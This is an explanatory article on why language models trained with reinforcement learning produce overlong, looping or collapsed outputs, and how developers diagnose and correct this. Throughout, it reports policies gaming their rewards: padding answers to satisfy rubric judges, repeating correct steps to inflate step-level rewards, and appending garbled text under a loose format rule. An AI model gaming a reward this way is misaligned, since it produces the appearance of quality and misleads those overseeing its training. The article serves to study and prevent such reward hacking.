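On Arena-Hard, the base model's answers had a median length of 613 tokens but a mean of 1,444, because more than a quarter of them ran to the 4,096-token limit. After any of these training runs, at most 3.2% of answers reached the limit. The mean fell while the median rose, so training taught the model both to end its answers before the limit and to make its typical answer somewhat longer.

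The median length of answers to mathematics problems changed little, from 466 tokens for the base model to between 433 and 557 after training. A reward without a token penalty therefore doesn't always produce long reasoning. But these runs were short, with 60 rounds of rollouts and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the model wasn't in a reasoning mode. Ring-Zero's traces grew over thousands of steps, with token limits that rose to 64,000.

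### Model judges and the growth towards the limit

Many professional tasks have no single right answer to check. Developers increasingly use a *rubric* instead, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. The basic score is

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. Suppose a legal question has ten criteria worth one point each, and a 1,000-token answer meets five of them. If another 1,000 tokens meet two more, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A further 1,000 tokens that meet no more criteria leave it at 0.7, unless they commit one of the listed faults. Adding text can therefore raise the policy's reward with little risk of lowering it.

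In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B this way on legal and financial tasks, with a range of judge models. Responses at first averaged about 1,900 tokens on the legal tasks and 2,400 on the financial ones. By the end of training, both averaged about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. This happened with every judge they tried on these tasks. Depending on the run, the limit cut off 35–96% of the final responses.

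The judges differed widely in price and accuracy, so the quirks of one judge can't explain the growth. The cause is more likely something the runs shared. They all used rubric scores, and none had an effective penalty for drifting from the starting model. The growth could also come from a length bias common to all the judges or from the loss, since no run used a different kind of reward for comparison.

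The token limit also works differently here than in mathematics, because a legal analysis that stops mid-sentence can still meet most of its criteria. The limit then caps the length without training the policy to finish.

Plesner and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the added text was useful elaboration or padding. The financial run trained with GPT oss 120B as judge suggests that at least some of it didn't help. In that run, the share of responses cut off rose from 9% to 96%, and the final policy scored 0.38 with three stronger reference judges, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for policies trained with four other judges. But this is only one run, and the low score may have come from some other problem with the judge.

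#### Rubrics for the reasoning itself

A rubric can also score the reasoning trace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one to train a model that answers questions about recordings. They report that longer traces tended to score higher because they met more criteria. The model could exploit this with redundant, circular or invented reasoning, so they had to add a length penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on three tests was 0.6 to 1.2 points lower, which suggests that the extra reasoning was slightly harmful.

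Their rubrics also change during training. The judge drops any criterion that all rollouts in a group meet or all fail, and proposes new ones based on how the rollouts differ. This keeps the policy learning, but it may also keep rewarding length, because the rubric keeps gaining harder items that the policy could meet by writing more. A fixed rubric would stop rewarding extra text once the policy met every item.

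### Rewards that pay for repetition

Rubrics at least ask for different content in each criterion. Some other rewards pay for the same content again.

#### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a trace instead of only the final answer. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a response, so a policy can increase its reward by repeating steps. For example, a correct solution with four steps that score 0.9 each has a total reward of 3.6. If the policy restates one of them ten more times, the total rises to 12.6 without any progress on the problem.

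In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that policies could get high rewards by repeating steps that were correct but unnecessary. Reward models that were good at picking the best of several finished answers sometimes gave worse training results than a correctness reward alone. Doing well at picking answers is therefore no evidence that a reward model is safe to use in training. Their proposed remedies cap the total reward for a trace, so a policy can't keep gaining reward by repeating steps.

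Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to repeat an average step, but a model can still raise its reward by adding trivial ones. Suppose one step in a four-step solution is doubtful and scores 0.4, while the others score 0.9. The average is 0.78. Adding six trivial steps that score 1.0, such as restating the question, raises it to 0.91, even though the doubtful step is still there. Using the lowest score in the trace would close this loophole, since extra steps can lower the minimum but never raise it.

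#### Bonuses for length

Some developers have deliberately rewarded length to encourage a model to keep trying on problems it can't yet solve. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a reward that favoured short correct answers but penalised wrong answers less if they were long. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them.

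The arithmetic of GRPO shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1 plus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, and all four rollouts for a problem are wrong:

| Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.9 | −1.03 |
| 2,000 | −0.8 | −0.65 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | 0.09 |
| 8,000 | −0.2 | 1.58 |

If all four answers in a group are wrong, a plain correctness reward gives each an advantage of zero. Adding the length bonus gives the longest wrong answer an advantage of 1.58, almost as much as the 1.73 that a single right answer would get in a group of four. When the policy can't solve the problem, the easiest way to raise its reward is to write more, and copying earlier text is a very easy way to do that. This kind of reward can therefore turn overlong reasoning into loops.

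### A format reward that didn't require an ending

Ring-Zero's reward gave one point for a right answer and one for the right format. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the format rule on the model with 104 billion weights. The looser version only required the reasoning to sit between an opening and a closing marker. The stricter one also required a second pair of markers around the answer and the stop token immediately after the final marker.

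Under the looser rule, responses got longer quickly while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model gave its answer, then kept writing garbled text without stopping. The stricter rule prevented this.

The looser rule neither rewarded nor penalised the garbled text. A response with a right answer and a long meaningless ending received the full reward, so training would have reinforced all its tokens, including the meaningless ones. If those runs used the token-level loss from Ring-Zero's first stage, a long ending would also have contributed most of the update, which might be why the reward didn't improve.

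This is a failure to stop after answering rather than overlong reasoning before the answer. The two can be distinguished by counting the tokens before and after the answer separately, but not from the total token count alone.

### When length collapses

A reward can also make responses far too short. In the worst case Plesner and colleagues report, they trained Qwen3 1.7B on medical questions with LFM2 24B as the judge. The average response fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The judge's scores barely correlated with those of the reference judges.

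They don't explain the collapse, but the rubric formula suggests a possible reason. A one-token reply meets almost no criteria, good or bad, so it scores about zero. If an unreliable judge often reports faults that aren't there, a full answer can score below zero, which is worse than the one-token reply. The 8B model trained with the same judge didn't collapse and scored slightly above its starting level on the hard questions, so the judge can't be the whole explanation.

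A length penalty that is too strong does similar damage more gradually. When Yu and colleagues raised the penalty above its best setting, accuracy fell on all three tests. Shorter output after a change to the reward is therefore an improvement only if accuracy holds.

### Finding the cause in the training logs

A developer can find some of these faults before any retraining by editing a few dozen saved responses and running them through the reward function again. Repeating one reasoning step ten times, adding a true but irrelevant paragraph, or adding a page of nonsense after the answer should not raise the score, and the nonsense should lower it. If deleting the second half of the reasoning while keeping the answer leaves the score unchanged, the reward does not penalize extra tokens, which is normal for a correctness check. Replacing the whole response with a single word should give a lower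 score than an ordinary honest attempt.

The logs then show which weakness the policy has used. They need to record each part of the reward separately, because the total can rise when a format or rubric score improves but correctness does not. They also need to include the loop rate and the same length measurements used to test the averaging rule.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Next test |
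|---|---|---|
| Traces lengthen on questions already solved at the start | No token cost, perhaps with too few easy problems | Put moderately easy problems back |
| Traces lengthen mainly on newly solved problems | Useful reasoning | Shorten the traces and see whether accuracy falls |
| Total length rises, but only after the answer | A format reward that doesn't require an ending | Give format credit only if the stop token follows the answer |
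| Rubric score, length and cut-off share rise together | Credit for each extra criterion | Remove paragraphs and score again |
| Step score rises but accuracy doesn't | Step rewards that add up | Count repeated steps |
| Wrong answers lengthen and loop on unsolved problems | A bonus for length | Train without the bonus |
| Responses shrink and accuracy falls | An unreliable judge or too strong a length penalty | Compare the scores of short replies and full answers |

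These patterns can overlap, and the averaging rule can also produce the first one. To confirm a cause, the developer can repeat the retraining test used for the averaging rule, changing only one part of the reward or the mix of problems. Keeping the token limit fixed matters most when comparing a correctness check with a rubric, because being cut off usually lowers a response's reward much more under the correctness check.

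## Correcting the cause and testing the correction

A correction should change only the part of training that the tests identified as the cause. A general penalty on length can shorten output regardless of why it was long, but it can also remove text that the model needed, and it won't fix a missing stop token.

| Cause | Correction | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or a low temperature | Raise the temperature or penalise repeats during decoding | More random token choices | The weights still favour the loop |
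| Stop tokens missing from the loss | Restore them and fine-tune again | Repeating the later stages | Long examples still teach long answers |
| Repetitive text or looping traces | Remove them, or use unlikelihood training | Worse prediction of useful repetition | The student still can't learn a hard step |
| Length bias in the pairs or reward model | Balance the pairs or debias the reward model | Less credit for useful detail | Another bias grows |
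| The sum over tokens in DPO | Equal token counts or a length-normalised loss | A new DPO run | Bias in the pairs remains |
| The averaging rule in reinforcement learning | Change it, for example to Dr. GRPO's | A new reinforcement learning run | The effect on length can go either way |
| A reward with no cost for tokens | Add a length penalty | Accuracy on some problems | Short wrong answers score well |
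| Loops that remain after fine-tuning | Train against the loops themselves | Collecting looping outputs | New loops replace the old ones |

Correcting an early training stage means repeating every stage after it, so developers may prefer to correct a fault in a later stage than the one where it began, as Liquid AI did with loops.

### Removing length bias from a reward model

The simplest way to debias a reward model is to subtract a fixed amount per token from its scores. This assumes that the bonus for length grows at the same rate in short and long answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the bonus instead. They trained a reward model in the usual way, so it picked up the bias, then trained a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then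 flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

They then trained the reward model further with a second term in its loss:

loss = preference loss + |correlation between the score and the score predicted from length|

The preference loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The added term is smallest when the scores no longer follow the fitted curve. The two networks took turns training, eight steps at a time, so that the curve was refitted as the reward model changed. The table shows accuracy on test pairs of dialogue replies, with separate columns for pairs in which people preferred the longer reply and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one.

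| Reward model | All pairs | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, debiased | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, debiased | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Accuracy fell on the pairs where favouring length helps and rose on the others, as expected when a reward model stops relying on length. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained a language model on them with DPO. With the debiased Qwen model's labels, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and the length-controlled win rate against the fine-tuned model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Subtracting a fixed amount per token shortened answers less, to 227 tokens, with a win rate of 57.7%.

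The method requires an extra network and more training, and it may overcorrect. Zhao and colleagues question whether the correlation between quality and length should be zero, since people often want detail. The loss also calculates the correlation over a batch of answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found with another correction that a pooled correlation can fall almost to zero while the reward model still scores one length higher among answers to the same prompt.

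#### Training on controlled rewrites

Another approach is to train the reward model on rewritten answers in which only the length or only the content has changed. Suppose a reward model prefers answer A, at 300 tokens, to answer B, at 120. A language model rewrites A in 120 tokens with the same meaning. If the reward model prefers B to the shortened A, length probably decided the original comparison. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add this new pair to the training data, with B marked as better. They also add pairs in which A is marked as better than a rewrite of the same length with worse content, such as missing details.

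They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, then used GPT-4o-mini to write several versions of each answer. In 47% of the pairs they tested, more than half of the length changes reversed the reward model's choice. Filtering left about 412,000 new training pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained model on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would score 50%. On the first version of RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. Retraining therefore removed most of the model's preference for length without making it much better at recognising quality.

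Even so, reinforcement learning with the new reward model produced answers 45% shorter than those produced with the old one. The length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The rise in the ordinary rate matters more because judges usually favour longer answers.

The method needs many rewrites, and they must be accurate. If shortening A removes a useful fact, B may actually be better, and the new pair then provides no evidence about length. The labels also come from a reward model rather than new human judgements. Training only a small set of added weights wasn't enough, since accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs stayed at 24.8%.

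### Three ways to charge for length

For overlong reasoning, developers usually change the reward for each rollout. If R is the reward for correctness, the main options are:

fixed limit: new reward = R if the length is within the limit, otherwise 0

additive penalty: new reward = R − λ × length

multiplicative penalty: new reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The constants λ and α set the strength of the penalty. The table applies all three to an invented group of four rollouts averaging 4,000 tokens. The limit is 6,000 tokens, the additive penalty is 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, and α is 1/3.

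| Rollout | Fixed limit | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 0 | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 3,500 tokens | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The additive penalty ranks the 500-token wrong answer above the 8,000-token right one. The group's average reward of −0.3 lies between their rewards, so training makes the short wrong answer more probable and the long right answer less probable. Under the fixed limit, the long right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. The multiplicative penalty ranks the shorter right answer above the longer one but keeps both right answers above both wrong ones.

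A weaker additive penalty would fix this ranking. At 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the 7,500 extra tokens in the longer answer would subtract only 0.15 from its reward, much less than the one point for a correct answer. But weakening the penalty doesn't help when every rollout in a group is wrong. Their rewards then differ only by length, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the penalty's weight λ. However small the penalty, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage and the longest gets the lowest, the reverse of the earlier example with a length bonus. The policy learns to stop early on problems it can't solve. Under the multiplicative penalty, all four rollouts score zero and there is no update.

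Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared additive and multiplicative penalties in a study from March 2026. At every strength they tried, the additive penalty quickly shortened responses and lowered the reward for correctness. With the multiplicative penalty, that reward kept rising. They also trained a 7-billion-weight reasoning model with the multiplicative penalty and with plain GRPO:

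| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GRPO with multiplicative penalty | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

The penalty also reduced verbosity. Training Qwen3-8B on chat prompts with a reward model and plain GRPO doubled its average answer length on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the penalty, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher.

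The strength, α, still needs careful tuning. Li and colleagues choose the largest α at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost always scores at least the group average. In their experiments, this was 0.33. At 1.0, responses became much shorter, but accuracy improved little over the starting model.

A multiplicative penalty also needs rewards that are never negative. If a wrong answer earns −1, dividing by a number that grows with length brings its reward closer to zero, so long wrong answers score higher than short ones.

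### Letting quality set the direction

Multiplication is less safe when rewards are graded rather than right or wrong. Suppose a reward model gives 0.70 to a 6,000-token answer and 0.66 to a 2,000-token one. With α at 1/3, the rewards become 0.47 and 0.57, so training discourages the answer that the reward model scored higher.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied Li and colleagues' penalty to saved groups of rollouts to measure how often it reverses the sign of an advantage. It reversed 11.7% of the advantages with graded rewards, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

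Their own method, published in September 2026, calculates each advantage A from quality alone and only then considers length:

new advantage = A + λ × h

Here h is zero for every answer with a negative advantage, and for every answer longer than the average of those with positive advantages. Shorter answers with positive advantages get an h between 0 and 1:

h = the smaller of 1 and (average length − length) / (c × average length)

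The constant c sets how much shorter an answer has to be to earn the full bonus. If the answers with positive advantages average 1,000 tokens and c is 0.5, a 750-token answer gets half the bonus and a 500-token answer gets all of it. Since the bonus only increases advantages that are already positive, it can't change whether training encourages or discourages an answer. The bonus's strength, λ, is larger in groups where the good answers are close in quality.

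The table gives average scores on three tests of instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing, with average tokens per response, including reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
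| Length bonus on good answers | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

Both length methods cut about a third of the tokens, but the bonus kept almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning, while the multiplicative penalty lost a quarter or more. Reversed signs explain part of the loss. When Weng and colleagues corrected only the advantages whose signs the multiplicative penalty had reversed, Qwen3-4B kept 80–87% of the improvement instead of 75.5%. Their own method kept only 82% when they held its strength, λ, constant, so varying λ matters too.

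These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found no loss from the multiplicative penalty on chat prompts. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B, but they used different prompts and mostly different tests, and each found its own method best. The sign reversals are a good reason to prefer the bonus when rewards are graded, but there is less reason to expect it to do better when rewards only mark answers right or wrong.

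The bonus also can't correct a biased quality score. If the reward model gives its highest scores to padded answers, those answers keep positive advantages, so training still encourages them. The developer has to debias the reward model first.

### Training against loops

Liquid AI has described two ways to remove loops through training. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 article about a small reasoning model, the company gives the loop rate after each stage:

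| Stage | What the developers did | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, between pretraining and fine-tuning | Included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained on synthetic reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| DPO | Used looping answers as the rejected ones | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | Penalised repeated word sequences early on | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning on more traces barely changed the looping rate. For DPO, the developers took six answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model, five sampled and one greedy. The answer that a judge model rated highest became the chosen answer. If any answer looped, a looping one became the rejected answer, regardless of how the judge rated it. This stage removed 71% of the remaining loops. Using the model's own outputs as rejected answers should also limit the squeezing effect.

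Reinforcement learning removed 92% of the remaining loops. A repetition penalty in the reward lowers the score of a rollout that repeats sequences of words, much as unlikelihood training penalises repeats in the loss. This penalty changes the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs, unlike a decoding penalty, which has to act on every output. It could fail if the model learns to repeat an idea in new words or to avoid repeating a formula that it needs.

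Comparing the stages can't show how much each change contributed, because reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers and the final model merges the weights of several checkpoints. A fair test would repeat DPO using the answers the judge scored lowest as the rejected ones, and repeat reinforcement learning without the repetition penalty.

#### Retraining the token that starts a loop

*Antidoom*, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, makes a much narrower change. The model first writes answers to prompts that tend to cause loops, and a detector finds the first token of the first repeat. In the lease example, this is the "The" that begins the second copy of the sentence about notice. The software collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point, such as "Rent" and "Pets". Training lowers the score of "The" there, raises the scores of the alternatives,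 and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

The tokens that most often started loops in one model were " the" (11.4% of loops), " So" (4.5%) and "Alternatively" (3.2%). These tokens are useful elsewhere, so the developers limit how often each appears in the training set. Suppressing them too strongly made the model reason worse.

The share of outputs with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding in Qwen3.5-4B, another developer's model. Test scores rose for both. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in looping, because the training data taught no new mathematics or programming. These figures and the stage-by-stage ones are Liquid AI's own results, and the two articles may not count loops in the same way.

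The method takes little compute. For the LFM2.5 checkpoint, collecting the data took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one. But too much training damaged the model and often created new loops. The developers stopped when the alternatives became more likely than the loop-starting token in 35% of examples, which typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Even then, other tokens sometimes started causing loops, so the developers recommend further rounds on the retrained model's own outputs.

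Removing loops can also change the best sampling temperature. Before Antidoom, the LFM2.5 checkpoint scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, it scored best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse at temperature 1. A developer who raised the temperature to avoid loops should therefore retest lower settings after the correction.

### When the correction goes too far

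A length correction can remove reasoning that the model needs. Li and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps, on the difficult AIME problems and the generally easier MATH-500:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit, 8k tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Fixed limit, 4k tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
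| Additive penalty on right answers | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The 4k limit cuts token use on MATH-500 by three quarters and lowers accuracy there by less than one point, but it lowers accuracy on the AIME by 8.5 points. The additive penalty in the fourth row applied only to correct answers and compared each answer's length with its group's average. It preserved accuracy on the AIME but lowered it by 27 points on MATH-500, so testing only hard problems would have missed a serious fault.

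Accuracy can also fall on one kind of test but not another, so the choice of test can hide the loss. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but accuracy on the open factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

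Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. One plausible reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found that none was reported with enough information to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend tracking confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, alongside length.

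#### Shorter text that is harder to read

A model can also save tokens by making its sentences denser. In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested this in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences had two correct forms, one shorter than the other, such as "She was sure that he had left" and "She was sure he had left".

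The model used the shorter form more often as the length penalty grew. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, any length penalty made it drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions used in training, whereas people choose between the two forms according to context. The model also began to drop "that" more often in constructions not used in training. Only one of four unrelated kinds of shortening became more common, and only without the drift penalty, which suggests that keeping the drift penalty helps.

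Clark and colleagues also examined text from nine recent models. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people do, and more often gave nonliving subjects to verbs that normally need a living one. Most also stacked more nouns together in conversation. Earlier research links these features to slower or more difficult reading. Clark and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics and code rewards dense information and gives little weight to whether a person can follow it.

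The small experiment shows that a length penalty can cause such a change, but not that it did so in the recent models, whose training the researchers couldn't vary. Some of the density may also come from next-token training. *The Density of Thought* (2026) found that models gave higher probability to complex sentences even when simple and complex ones were equally common in training. Developers can apparently reduce the density whatever its cause, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

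Dense text doesn't necessarily take longer to read overall. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 human articles with rewrites by a language model. The rewrites used longer, rarer words, which raised the predicted reading time per word, but they were short enough that the predicted total was slightly lower. A model trained on eye-tracking data made these predictions, so the study doesn't show how well real readers understood either version.

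### The final test

In the final test, the developer compares the original and corrected models on the same prompts, with the same decoding settings and software. The prompts should be new to both models and should not have been used to choose the penalty's strength. They should include questions with short answers, open-ended requests, and easy and hard reasoning problems. The developer should also repeat the measurement that identified the cause. If answers became shorter but a supposedly debiased reward model still scores padded answers higher, something other than the debiasing shortened them.

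#### Accuracy at equal token budgets

For reasoning, the developer gives both models the same series of token limits and counts an unfinished response as wrong. These invented results show why a single limit isn't enough:

| Token limit | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22% | 41% |
| 8,000 | 55% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 68% | 61% |

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the correction looks like a large improvement. With a limit of 32,000, the corrected model scores seven points lower than the original, probably because it does worse on problems that need long reasoning. Which model is better depends on how many tokens the developer can allow. Splitting the results by difficulty would show where the loss occurs. The developer should also record how many tokens each model uses at each limit, since a model may stop well before reaching it.

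#### Loop rates across temperatures

The developer should measure how often outputs loop at temperature zero, the recommended temperature and a few values in between, using the same detector each time and no repetition penalty. A correction that works only at the recommended temperature may have left the weakness in place. Measuring low loop rates takes large samples. If none of 300 outputs loops, the true rate could still be about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without a loop. The developer should also read some of the longest unflagged outputs to check for repeated ideas.

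#### Whether people find the answers complete

Token counts and automatic judges can fail to show that an answer left out a fact the user needed, so people should compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For each answer, they should note anything missing, anything they would remove and any sentence they had to read twice. It also helps to have them answer a question or carry out a task using only the text, because readers can misunderstand an answer they find clear. For technical prompts, the readers need to know enough about the subject to notice an omission.

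If people find more omissions in the corrected model's answers, the developer should weaken the correction and run the comparison again. If the answers are complete but hard to follow, a sensible first change is to weaken the length penalty or strengthen the drift penalty. A slightly longer answer may be better if it lets the reader understand it the first time.
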